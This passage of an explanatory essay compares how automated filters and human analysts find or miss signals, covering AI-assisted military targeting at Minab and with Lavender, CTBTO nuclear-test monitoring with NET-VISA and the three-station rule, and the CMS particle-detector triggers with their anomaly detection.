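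Neither arrangement appears to have given reviewers a reliable way to record a different explanation. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab recorded them in a tool that the people building the target list did not use. In the Israeli case, the officers described a choice between accepting and rejecting a name. A reviewer who thought a man was a policeman could presumably reject him, but nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that the software would use this explanation to reassess other men with similar records.

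The items the software did not nominate are the least examined. There is no published discard sample for Maven. Producing one would require people to watch some of the video in which the detectors found nothing. Israel's reported check covered only people whom Lavender had marked. Examining unmarked people would have shown how many civilians also changed phones often or shared a group with a militant, which is needed to judge how strong those signs are. It would also have required the military to collect and study more information about people it had no reason to suspect.

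### Required checks and optional ones

The broadest requirement comes from the laws of war, which oblige an attacker to take every feasible step to confirm that a target is military. The United Nations mission that investigated the Minab strike concluded that the US had not done so. People can disagree about what is feasible, especially when a government set the deadline itself. US military doctrine, revised in April 2026, is more specific about who is responsible than about which checks they must complete.

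| Safeguard | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing military from civilian objects | Required of commanders and planners |
| Guidance on civilian injuries and positive identification | Doctrine says commands "should" establish it |
| Target vetting, a further check of the underlying intelligence | Optional |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | Not mandatory, though it had become routine |
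| Sharing target data between systems | Doctrine says it "should" happen, but some databases remain unconnected |
| Regular retesting and adjustment of the software | Recommended by Ish and colleagues |

Target vetting is the closest of these to independent confirmation, because officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it was unclear whether this included the optional vetting. Published accounts of the doctrine mention no minimum time for review.

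The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it covers weapon systems, and the Maven Smart System recommends targets to people who then order the strikes. It is therefore doubtful whether the directive's testing requirements apply to the software that determines what those people see.

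The Israeli military says its directives require an analyst to verify each target independently. If so, the dispute over Lavender is partly about whether officers followed that rule. The rule can also accomplish very little if a 20-second look satisfies it.

In a model by Ish and colleagues, the best threshold is usually the one at which the software marks exactly as many items as analysts can review. If ten analysts each work eight hours and need half an hour per item, the software should mark 160 items a day. Reviewing 1,000 a day would take 63 analysts. The model measures the harm of a false alarm in wasted analyst time, which suits software that recommends reports to read. When a false alarm can kill people, spare analyst time is a poor reason to nominate a weak target. A military could use the calculation to set an upper limit on nominations and still require each one to meet a fixed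 standard of evidence.

They also recommend regularly retesting the software's accuracy and how people use it. A retest would have to include the local background and weather to reveal a drop like the one in the Philippines. Testers would also have to check whether analysts still have as much time per item as they did when the system was introduced. At Central Command, the workload and the number of civilian-harm staff had both changed by February 2026.

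Some of the repairs proposed since Minab involve more software. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some. Such a tool can compare only the records it receives. If the 2019 remarks had stayed in a separate system, the tool could have flagged the entry's age but would not have had access to the analyst's explanation.

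Some targeting experts have suggested comparing targets with public maps, a source independent of the military's own database. Semafor reported that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site. An automatic comparison could have prompted someone to look again, although public maps are also incomplete and an adversary could falsify them.

Connecting the official databases would help more directly, but the Pentagon has been slow to do it. Its main targeting database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry, and the move to a replacement is years behind schedule. Keeping the records current also takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

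All of this work requires trained people. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, found that artificial intelligence would not solve the Air Force's analysis problems without analysts who had the right skills. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, the year Maven began, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

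## Nuclear-test monitoring, where analysts can return to the raw signal

At Minab, the current image that would have shown a school apparently never reached the reviewers. Analysts who watch for nuclear tests, by contrast, can open the original recording from a monitoring station, correct the software's analysis of it, and add events the software missed. From 2010 to 2022, they added about 36 events a day.

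The analysts work in Vienna at the International Data Centre of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force. Nine more states, including the United States and China, still have to ratify it, according to *Less testing was a choice* by Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary. The monitoring network already runs provisionally, and by the end of 2025 it had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most stations record ground vibrations. Others record sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

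### From vibrations to a bulletin

For each station's recording, the first filter compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. If the threshold were three, a second of shaking four times as strong as the previous minute would count. The software saves the time and strength of the detection and, if possible, the direction the wave came from. Later automatic stages use these measurements instead of the recording.

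The software then labels the wave by type. An earthquake or explosion sends out P waves, which compress the rock as they pass, and slower S waves, which move it from side to side. The software uses the label to work out how long the wave travelled.

Next, the Global Association program, developed in the 1990s, looks for detections at different stations that could have come from one event. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and tests which combinations of detections fit an event in each cell. The centre publishes three automatic event lists, about one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. Between lists, it requests recordings from auxiliary stations, which supplement the primary network. It bases these requests on the events already listed, so an event missing from the first list may also be supported by less data later.

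Analysts start from the six-hour list. *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* (Graham and Le Bras) describes four passes, in which analysts correct the listed events, look for missing ones, and check the results twice. Everything they save goes into the Late Event Bulletin, called the analysts' bulletin below. Events that also meet a stricter rule go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the official bulletin.

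### An event that vanished between two lists

*Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) traces one event that the software found and then lost. The event, off the coast of central Chile, had a magnitude of 4.4, larger than the 4.1 the centre measured for North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

Eight seismic stations detected the event. For the one-hour list, the software combined detections from four of them, in Argentina, Bolivia and Siberia. The event was missing from the four-hour and six-hour lists.

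The software locates an event by adjusting estimates of its latitude, longitude, depth and starting time until the predicted arrival times match the observed ones as closely as possible. Three arrival times are too few to determine these four values, so the software also needs more stations, a measurement of direction, or an assumed depth. The location is less certain in directions where no station detected the event, and around the Chilean event such a gap spanned 183°.

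If software mislabels a seismic wave, it can fail to group that detection with others from the same event. At a distance of 1,000 kilometres, a P wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second arrives after 125 seconds, and an S wave travelling at 4.5 kilometres a second arrives after 222. If the software labels the P wave as an S wave, it will place the start of the event 97 seconds too early, so the detection will look unrelated to the correctly labelled ones.

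In the Chilean case, the software had mislabeled almost every wave. This problem was common at the Bolivian station. For events in the same area from 2010 to 2022, the software labeled 130 waves as Pn (a P wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle), while analysts gave 1,913 waves that label.

Wang and colleagues do not prove that the wrong names removed the event from the later lists. The signals at the nearest stations were also faint and began gradually, and the region had no seismic arrays, which are groups of sensors that measure a wave's direction well. But a lower detection threshold would not have fixed the problem, because the software already had the necessary detections and analysts restored the event by connecting them.

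### What analysts reject and what they add

Analysts can move an arrival time, relabel a wave, or attach a signal that the software never detected. They can also separate events that the software merged and join pieces of a large event that it split. Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* lists the ways to find missing events: analysts can display the predicted arrival times of a suspected event, check a second program's suggestions, or look through the raw recordings. The centre has archived about 30 years of data, so later researchers can also go back to it. If a drone sends only short messages, neither analysts nor later researchers can make these corrections or searches.

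Analysts reject about 43% of the events on the final automatic list as false. Estimates of how many events they add depend on how researchers match that list to the analysts' bulletin. Wang and colleagues compared identification numbers and found 167,966 added events from January 2010 to November 2022, or 27% of the bulletin. A different matching method gave 36%, and the abstract of their talk gives about 20%. Ali and Alamneh estimate that about 17% of the official bulletin comes from scanning.

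The figures of 43% and 27% are consistent. In 2013 the software listed 54,327 events, or 149 a day. If analysts rejected 43% of them, they kept 85 a day. Their bulletin contained 117 a day, so they must have added about 32, or 28% of the bulletin. Measured against the bulletin, the automatic list had a precision of 57% and a recall of about 72%.

Analysts can review items this closely because the queue is short and more than half of it is real, compared with less than 1% in the million-item example. But the seismic analysts get almost all their practice on earthquakes. From 2000 to 2024 they saved 1,019,870 events, and only six were declared North Korean nuclear tests. The older software detected all six, which is reassuring about large explosions but is little evidence that it would detect small or concealed ones.

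Analysts also do not search all the recordings from beginning to end. An account of the centre's procedures up to 2020 describes much of the manual scanning as opportunistic, meaning that an analyst reviewing one event notices a strong signal that belongs to no event and investigates it. A weak signal that arrives when nothing else draws attention to that station could easily go unnoticed, even though anyone with access could open the recording.

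### The three-station rule

To enter the official bulletin, an event must have been located with the help of at least three primary stations. Each measurement also has a weight based on its type, and the weights must total more than 4.5. The rule dates from an international trial of the monitoring system in the 1990s. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos of Geoscience Australia explain that its designers wanted to limit the load on analysts and on the automatic software.

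Requiring detections at several stations provides corroboration because the stations' errors are usually independent. Wind or traffic that shakes a sensor in Bolivia will not shake one in Siberia. The errors are less independent after a large earthquake, when echoes reach stations all over the world and can cause false detections at several of them.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of requiring detections at three stations instead of two. Suppose eight stations are close enough to detect a small event, and each independently has a 20% chance of doing so. At least two will detect it 50% of the time, but at least three only 20% of the time. Now suppose that no event occurs and that each station independently has a 1% chance of recording noise at a time consistent with a single event. Two or more will do so about once in 370 trials, and three or more about once in 18,500. Requiring a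 third station therefore cuts false events by a factor of about 50, but it also loses more than half of the small real events that a two-station rule would have caught.

Losses of this kind are an old problem. Mykkeltveit (1995) listed 207 events from the first eight months of 1995 that appeared in the bulletin of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory, but not in the trial's official bulletin. NORSAR's analysts, who knew their instruments well, believed that all 207 were real. But the estimated locations could be wrong by several hundred kilometres, and data from more stations would have improved them.

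Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that the rule excluded 4% of the analysts' events from the official bulletin in 2002, 18% in 2011 and about 25% in recent years. In 2024 the analysts' bulletin had 47,553 events and the official one had 34,849. The excluded share rose as the network gained many stations that detect airborne sound, which often reaches only two stations even when the source is strong.

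*Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (Nikolova and Spiliopoulos, 2025) proposes accepting events with two primary stations and a weight above 3.5 if the location uncertainty covers less than 10,000 square kilometres. The official bulletin would grow by about 10% to 17%. Analysts have already reviewed these events, so the fiftyfold increase in the example would not apply and the change should add little work. The trade seems reasonable, since the present rule counts stations and the proposal would also limit the location uncertainty.

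After the official bulletin, the centre applies another filter, a set of automatic tests that screen out events with natural or other non-nuclear causes. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect these tests to skip 35% of events because their magnitude is below 3.5. They expect another 19% to have too little data, 32% to be screened out, and 14% to remain. The events that analysts add have magnitudes centred on about 3.5, so many of them are probably never tested.

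Lowering all these limits would soon overwhelm the analysts. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a network that caught all events down to one unit lower might give the analysts ten times as many to review.

### NET-VISA and the stations that recorded nothing

In 2009, computer scientists and CTBTO staff began developing a replacement for Global Association. Their program, NET-VISA, starts from the same detections but uses a probability model to decide which events best explain them. Each detection can be a wave from an event, part of the trailing vibration after an earlier wave, or a false detection. The program compares whole sets of events because each detection can support only one event.

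To score a possible event, NET-VISA multiplies the prior probability of an event at that place by a factor for each station. In simplified form, the factors are:

- station with a matching detection: chance of detecting the event × closeness of fit ÷ chance of such a detection without the event
- station with no detection: 1 − chance of detecting the event

The second factor lets the absence of a signal count as evidence. Suppose the prior odds of an event at a given place and time are 1 to 1,000, and three stations each record a signal that is 20 times more likely if the event occurred. The odds rise to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If two other stations recorded nothing, and each would have detected such an event 90% of the time, the odds fall a hundredfold and the probability drops to 7%. If each would have detected it only 10% of the time, the probability is still 87%. A rule that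 only counted the stations that recorded a signal would treat both cases the same.

NET-VISA cannot try every possible set of events, so it proposes events and then improves them. It finds starting points by treating detections as P waves, reassigns detections between events, and tries 100 random changes to an event's location, depth, size and time. It then deletes events that score too low. The final list contains only the best set it has found, so an analyst does not see any other set that explained the detections almost as well.

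The prior probability could count against a secret test, because earthquakes mostly recur in known zones and the test might take place somewhere else. The developers gave some probability even to locations with no recorded earthquakes. They also pointed to North Korea's 2013 test, which scored 821.5 in total even though its location contributed −12.7. Location scores that year ranged from −4.4 to −23.8.

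This is convincing for a large explosion. But the scores are logarithms, so the difference of 8.3 between North Korea's test and the most favoured location corresponds to a factor of about 4,000. An event with only three or four weak detections, which is what a country trying to hide a test would hope to produce, might not overcome that.

The published comparisons favour NET-VISA. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) credits it with a 60% reduction in missed events. The centre later ran both programs on the same detections, from July 2018 to July 2019, and compared them with the official bulletin:

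| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Official events that the program found | 70% | 86% |
| Listed events absent from the official bulletin | 56% | 53% |

Misses fell from 30% to 14%, a reduction of about 55%. The share of NET-VISA's events that were absent from the official bulletin (second row) also fell, but NET-VISA listed about 16% more events, so the number absent rose by roughly 9%. Some of these were real events that failed the three-station rule, but analysts would still have had to review them.

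NET-VISA also depends on the station detectors. If a wave passes a station without triggering its detector, the program treats that station as silent. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes a successor that models the recordings themselves and can recognise waveforms similar to those of earlier events. The successor was still a research project in 2020.

Analysts began using NET-VISA as a supplement in 2017, and all were using it from January 2018. After reviewing the older program's list, an analyst presses a button to see events that only NET-VISA has proposed. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) tested NET-VISA in a configuration representing the full operational system. In 2025, according to the CTBTO's annual report, the organisation's technical working group approved making NET-VISA's list the starting point for analysts. It is unclear whether the centre had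 made the switch by late 2026.

### Judging new software by the old software's list

The comparisons above use analysts' bulletins as the standard for accuracy. But for years analysts began with Global Association's list, so they saw every event on it but had to find any it had missed themselves. A new program could therefore score lower for detecting real events that nobody had noticed.

A hypothetical example with 100 real events shows how much this can distort a test. The old program lists 70, analysts find another 15, and nobody notices the remaining 15.

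| | Real events | Old program finds | New program finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the old program's list | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| Added by analysts | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Unnoticed | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| True recall | | 70% | 75% |
| Recall measured against the 85 known events | | 82% | 74% |

The new program finds more events but gets a lower score, and its 12 discoveries count as false alarms.

This makes one early result for NET-VISA more impressive. Developers ran it on data from 2013, when analysts had worked without its suggestions. Any advantage from the starting list should have gone to the older program, Global Association, but NET-VISA still matched the official bulletin better.

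The results for 2018 and 2019 are harder to interpret because analysts were by then reviewing NET-VISA's extra events, and the ones they accepted could enter the official bulletin. Any that did then counted as successes for NET-VISA and misses for Global Association. This is not simply circular, since the analysts had judged the events real, but no other program's suggestions had the same chance of being reviewed.

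A small trial shows that the bulletins were incomplete. Analysts reviewed 116 additional events that NET-VISA proposed for three days of data they had already finished, including the scanning. They accepted 42, or 14 a day, of which six met the rule for the official bulletin. A test against the original bulletin would have counted all 42 as errors. The analysts knew that the software had proposed the events, so they may have accepted too many, but the trial still suggests that a good program can find real events missing from the bulletin used to score it.

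Independent records offer a fairer test. The International Seismological Centre in Britain publishes a list of events whose locations are known to within five kilometres. For 2013, NET-VISA found more of these events than either Global Association or the analysts did, although eight of them appeared only in the analysts' bulletin. Locating an event this precisely usually requires many nearby stations, so the list is probably a better test of detection on well-monitored land than in the open ocean. Analysts could also search randomly chosen recordings without any automatic list, but this would take many hours.

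The same problem affects training. NET-VISA learns from the analysts' bulletin how often each station detects waves and how far arrival times differ from predictions. If analysts rarely notice a certain kind of event, the program has fewer examples from which to learn it. For years it relearned these values every week from the latest 60 days of data. The developers chose that period by giving a miss ten times the weight of a false alarm. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to values based on five to ten years of data. This should make the results more consistent, but much of that data comes from bulletins that began with Global Association's list. Once NET-VISA supplies the list, bulletins will tend to favour NET-VISA instead.

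Shashkin and colleagues also developed a new measure for comparing automatic lists with analysts' bulletins, but no such measure can correct for events missing from both.

### Radioactive traces and the event of 12 May 2010

In May 2010, stations in East Asia detected traces of radioactive gases and particles that might have come from a nuclear explosion. The monitoring system had never detected some of them before, according to researchers cited by The Korea Herald. The seismic network had reported no explosion. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in airborne radioactivity, argued in 2012 that the traces fitted a small North Korean test around 11 May.

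Seismologists then went back to the recordings from the five days in April and May that De Geer had proposed. They found no explosion above about a ton of TNT near the North Korean test site (summarised in Richards, 2015). That threshold assumes a well-coupled explosion, meaning one whose energy passes efficiently into the rock.

In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported an event near the site at about 00:09 universal time on 12 May 2010, just outside the days searched earlier. They had used data from Chinese stations about 80 to 200 kilometres away, which other researchers could not then obtain, according to *Discussion of a claimed explosion on 12 May 2010 in North Korea* (2015). They estimated a magnitude of 1.44 and a yield of 2.9 tons, and thought the event might have been a nuclear test. Floyd says the monitoring system can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes, about 170 times as large,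 so it is not surprising that the system did not report this one.

Different instruments, with different errors, measure radioactive gas and ground vibrations, so a seismic event could have strongly corroborated the radioactivity finding. But the two findings did not fit together well. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) contrasts the seismic estimate of 2.9 tons with earlier estimates of a few hundred tons based on the radioactivity. The seismic event was also later than De Geer's original date, although another analysis of the radioactivity had suggested a later time. Satellite images were inconclusive.

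Those who believed the test took place proposed that North Korea had set off the explosion in a large cavity, which would have muffled the vibrations. This is physically possible, but it is a further assumption that needs evidence. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis rejected the case for a test, mainly on grounds of method, in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015). In the version published by The National Interest as *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?*, he warned against "building a case by collecting coincidences".

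The warning matters because the strength of the corroboration depends on how widely researchers searched, as well as on what they found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six natural events of this size occur near the site each year. A ten-day search would then find at least one by chance about 15% of the time. If a search after a real test would find an event 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 6, which is useful support. If researchers extend the search to 30 days, the probability of finding an event by chance rises to 39% and the ratio falls to 2.3.

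The waveforms could also help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces relatively strong P waves, whereas in an earthquake rock slips along a fault and produces stronger S waves. *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* placed the event 4 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test and compared its P and S waves with those of known earthquakes and nuclear tests. At frequencies between 5 and 10 hertz, the event looked like an earthquake. If that result were five times as likely for an earthquake as for an explosion, it would reduce the likelihood ratio from 6 to 1.2, and the seismic event would provide almost no evidence of a nuclear test.

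This is better evidence than the coincidence in time and place because it concerns the type of event, but it still has weaknesses. The researchers developed their method with recordings from an open station in north-east China, but that station had no usable data for the event, so they had to use other stations. The explosions they compared the event with were also far larger, and a blast of a few tons might produce a different balance of waves.

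Even if the event was an earthquake, North Korea could have conducted a muffled test that left no visible seismic signal. The radioactive traces would then be real evidence of a test that seismic data could not corroborate. Paul Richards, a seismologist who had worked on the earlier search, noted that the best way to settle such a question is to inspect the site, but the treaty permits inspections only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts gathered in the Namibian desert to practise an inspection. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it was only the third such exercise in the organisation's 30 years.

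## Particle detectors that keep some of what they would reject

The analysts in Vienna can search old seismic recordings for events that everyone missed. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the CERN laboratory collides protons, usually have no recordings of the events they rejected. CMS, one of the ring's two large general-purpose detectors, keeps a full record of about one event in 4,000. Its physicists have spent more than a decade working out which parts of the data from the other events they can save.

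### Thirty million events a second

The protons travel in bunches. Up to 2,544 pairs of bunches meet inside CMS on each lap, and the bunches complete 11,245 laps a second, which makes nearly 30 million meetings a second. Physicists call each meeting an event, although about 60 pairs of protons may collide in it. A full record of one event takes up roughly a megabyte, so saving every event would mean storing 30 terabytes a second (Trocino, 2025, *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS*).

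The CMS collaboration's *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024) explains the bottlenecks. The detector's electronics can send out only about 100,000 full events a second. At higher rates, they would still be handling one event when the next arrived. Computing time and storage are also limited, but CMS can ease those limits by buying equipment.

Two filters, which physicists call triggers, reduce the flow. The Level-1 trigger runs on programmable chips and takes about 4 microseconds to accept or reject an event, during which another 160 bunches arrive. It uses coarse data from the muon detectors and the calorimeters, which measure energy, but no data from the inner tracker, which records the particles' paths. The high-level trigger is software that runs on about 220 computers. It receives the complete data for each event and spends an average of 0.4 seconds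 on it, running the quick tests first so that it can reject a poor event early.

| CMS in 2025 | Events per second | Size of each record |
|---|---|---|
| Bunches meet | 30 million | |
| Level-1 trigger accepts | 110,000 | |
| High-level trigger saves: standard records | 2,500 | About 1 megabyte |
| High-level trigger saves: "parked" records | 4,500 | About 1 megabyte |
| High-level trigger saves: reduced records | 30,000 | About 10 kilobytes |

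One event can appear in several of the last three rows. *Data squeezing in CMS* (Donato, 2026) gives slightly higher rates for the end of the running period, about 9,000 full records and 30,000 to 50,000 reduced ones a second. No newer figures will appear for some time, because the last proton collisions took place on 16 May 2026 (*The LHC completes its third run*, CERN Courier, 2026) and CMS expects to record its next collisions in 2030, after an upgrade.

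Most rejected events are low-energy collisions that physicists already understand well, but the thresholds that remove them also remove some that might be interesting. The standard triggers for pairs of muons require one muon to have a momentum of at least 17 GeV (giga-electronvolts, the usual unit for particle energies) and the other at least 8 GeV. A light new particle that decayed into two muons of 5 GeV each would fail that test, even if thousands appeared every day.

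### How far the comparison with intelligence goes

Physicists, like intelligence agencies, have to choose which data to keep before they know what they are looking for. Their choice is irreversible, as it is for a drone that cannot send or store its video. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, notes that no new elementary particle has appeared at the LHC since the Higgs boson, and asks whether physicists have thought of the right theory to test.

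Like the radar filters, a trigger can also miss objects that its designers did not think to look for. Standard triggers are designed for particles that decay immediately, at the point of collision. Some theories predict particles that travel some distance before decaying, so the resulting tracks do not point back to the collision. *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) explains that the usual methods work badly for these particles, partly because searching for displaced tracks takes more computing time. From 2022, CMS added triggers for them, some of which use the late arrival of energy in the calorimeters.

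In other respects, physicists at CMS have an easier job because they face no adversary. A new particle may be hard to detect, but it will not change its behaviour when physicists publish their thresholds.

Physicists also know what ordinary collisions produce far better than analysts know the ordinary life of a city. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts what most collisions produce and how often. Physicists simulate those collisions and check the simulation against real ones. Analysts have no comparable theory to predict, for example, how many pickups should be parked in a given place.

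The most important difference from intelligence work is that collisions repeat. CERN Courier puts the number of proton collisions in each of the two large detectors from 2022 to 2026 at about 4 × 10¹⁶. A new process that occurred once in 10¹³ collisions would have happened about 4,000 times in each detector. A trigger with a recall of only 5% (physicists call recall "efficiency") would still have kept 200 examples. Missing the other 3,800 would make the measurement less precise, but physicists could still find the process. An intelligence agency that misses the only relevant report doesn't get another. Repetition doesn't help if the trigger's recall for a process is zero, because the trigger would reject all 4,000 examples.

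### Thinned and random samples

The oldest fix is to keep a small fraction of the events that the main triggers would drop. CMS runs some triggers with looser conditions and "prescales" them, which means it keeps only a set fraction of the events that pass. For example, a looser trigger might accept events well below the main threshold and keep one in 1,000 of them. Each saved event then represents 1,000, so physicists can study events below the threshold without storing all of them.

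Looser triggers also let physicists measure recall. Suppose 2,000 events saved by a looser trigger turn out, on full analysis, to contain a muon that the main trigger should have accepted. If the main trigger accepted 1,900 of them, its recall for such muons is 95%. Trocino reports combined recall above 90% to 95% for muons, electrons and missing momentum (a sign of particles that escaped unseen), once they are well above the threshold. Nobody has published an equivalent measurement for NORAD's velocity gates or Maven's detectors. The method works only for things physicists can recognise in the sample, so they cannot use it to measure recall for an unknown particle.

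CMS also keeps "zero-bias" events, which it records regardless of what they contain, so they show what the detector measures without any selection. The anomaly triggers described below are trained on these events. A random sample is a poor way to find rare processes, though. If CMS saved one event in 30,000 at random, a process that occurred 1,000 times a year would appear in the sample about once in 30 years.

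### Smaller records of more events

A second solution is to save less data about each event so that more events can be kept. CMS does this with data scouting, which saves the high-level trigger's reconstruction of the particles and discards the raw detector signals. At the 2025 rates, scouting recorded more than four times as many events as the two streams of full records combined, while using about 4% as much bandwidth.

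That saving allows much lower thresholds. Scouting accepts pairs of muons with momenta of 3 GeV each. It also accepts events whose jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce, have a combined momentum of about 300 GeV, while the standard triggers require about 1,000 GeV. CMS first tried the method in the last weeks of 2011, after rising collision rates had forced it to raise the jet thresholds, which was removing data needed in searches for lighter particles.

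Scouting has produced at least one clear but modest discovery. It gave physicists their first observation of the eta meson, a particle known for decades, decaying into four muons. Searches for new particles have found none so far. *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (Simsek, 2026) reviews several that used scouting or parked data. They found no significant departure from the Standard Model, but they ruled out particles over ranges of mass and interaction strength that earlier searches could not reach.

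Physicists cannot go back to the raw signals, so if the high-level trigger reconstructed a particle badly, the mistake is permanent. CMS has reduced this risk by saving more data about each collision. The records now include individual particle candidates, which allowed physicists to work out afterwards which combinations had come from tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. They used this information to make the first search at a hadron collider for a new particle with a mass between 20 and 60 GeV that decays into two taus. More recently, CMS added the energy and timing of individual calorimeter signals, in case something unusual appears there.

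Intelligence systems could copy this with little extra storage. A spectral pipeline that cannot store every spectrum could store the ten best-matching materials and their scores for each pixel, instead of only the name of the best match.

Scouting begins after the Level-1 trigger, so it cannot recover the 99.6% of events that Level-1 rejects. CMS is building a version that would save Level-1's coarse measurements for every event, including those it rejects, and a demonstrator has run since 2024. Donato calculates that the full system could handle about 1.7 kilobytes per event.

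### Full records that wait

With parking, CMS instead saves the complete raw record and postpones reconstruction, which takes a lot of computing, until it has computers to spare. In 2012 this roughly doubled the number of events CMS could save, and physicists processed the extra ones the following year.

The largest campaign, in 2018, collected about 10 billion events containing pairs of particles made with b quarks. The trigger required a muon from the decay of one member of each pair but set no requirement for the other, so physicists also obtained 10 billion decays that no filter had selected. The other b-quark collections from the same period contained at most 500 million such decays. Selecting one particle and then studying its companion can provide an unselected sample of something rare. An analyst might similarly choose reports for one reason and then read everything else the same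 source had sent.

Parked data are useful only if somebody processes them, and the hyperspectral analysts rarely processed their unmatched data. CMS reconstructed its parked 2018 events in 2019, during a planned shutdown when no new data arrived. By 2025 it had enough computing power to process parked events promptly. Each parked event also takes up as much storage as an event in the standard stream, so parking could never cover more than a small part of what the triggers reject.

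### How AXOL1TL scores an event

Looser thresholds still favour what physicists expect. Since 2024, the CMS Level-1 trigger has also run two anomaly detection programs, which select events because they look unusual. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes both. AXOL1TL works on the objects Level-1 has already identified. CICADA works on an earlier, image-like map of energy in the calorimeters, so it can respond to patterns that do not form a recognisable object.

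AXOL1TL receives the momentum and direction of up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the size and direction of the missing momentum, which makes fewer than 60 numbers in all. A neural network called an encoder compresses these into a description with eight dimensions. During training, a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description. Training on zero-bias events makes the two networks good at compressing and rebuilding ordinary events. Training also penalises descriptions that stray from a standard bell curve centred on zero, so ordinary events tend to be near zero in all eight dimensions.

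The version that ran in 2024 used only the encoder, which saved space on the chip. For each dimension the encoder gives a mean, written μ, and the anomaly score is the sum of their squares:

score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

Because each mean is squared, one very unusual feature can outweigh several slightly unusual ones. If all eight means are 0.5, the score is 2, but if one of them is 4 and the rest are 0.5, the score is 17.75.

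Giacalone (2026) explains in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the developers changed the score in 2025. The fifth version adds up the squared differences between the input and the rebuilt event. For example, in invented units, inputs of 50, 40 and 10 that are rebuilt as 49, 41 and 10 give a score of 2. Inputs of 50, 40 and 90 that are rebuilt as 49, 41 and 30 give a score of 3,602, because the network had not learned to rebuild a third number that large.

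According to Pearkes (2025), such methods assume that anomalies are rare in the training data, differ from ordinary events, and are visible in the inputs. The first assumption is much safer here than it was for the drone, whose model of normal activity came to include a parked pickup. One strange event among billions of ordinary ones can hardly change what the network learns. The third assumption is less safe, because Level-1 has no tracker data, and a particle that is visible only in the tracker will look ordinary.

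### A threshold set by the permitted rate

The developers choose the score threshold based on how many events a second the trigger may pass on, because no score marks the point where new physics begins. If the limit is 1,000 out of 30 million, they need the score that only one zero-bias event in 30,000 exceeds. The trigger would therefore pass about 1,000 events a second even if every collision were ordinary.

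This keeps the trigger from overloading the rest of the system, but it also means that operators have to raise the threshold or retrain the network if all the scores rise. That may happen without any change in the physics, when more protons collide in each event or part of the detector ages. In 2024 CMS ran AXOL1TL with five thresholds at once. Events above the middle one went to scouting, which saved a reduced record, and those above the strictest went on to full reconstruction.

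The permitted rate also determines how much the trigger can add. The developers simulated a Higgs boson that decays through two light particles into four b quarks, an event the ordinary triggers often miss. Pearkes (2023) reports that adding AXOL1TL increased the share of these events that Level-1 kept by 46% at 1,000 events a second, by 100% at 5,000 and by 133% at 10,000. If the ordinary triggers kept 10% of them, for example, the total would rise to 14.6%, 20% or 23.3%. Raising the rate from 1,000 to 10,000 events a second uses ten times the bandwidth but less than triples the gain.

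### Four billion events and no discovery yet

CMS published its fullest account of the anomaly triggers, *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment*, in August 2026. During 2024 the two programs selected more than four billion events. Almost 740 million of these, about 18%, were events that no other Level-1 trigger would have kept. According to Vami, these unique events account for less than 1% of the Level-1 rate.

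The selected events contain clear signs of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, which nobody had programmed AXOL1TL to find. AXOL1TL favoured the Z, the rarer and heavier of the two, more strongly. This is good evidence that the score responds to real physics as well as to detector noise. It is not evidence of anything new, and the collaboration says the comparison was not a search.

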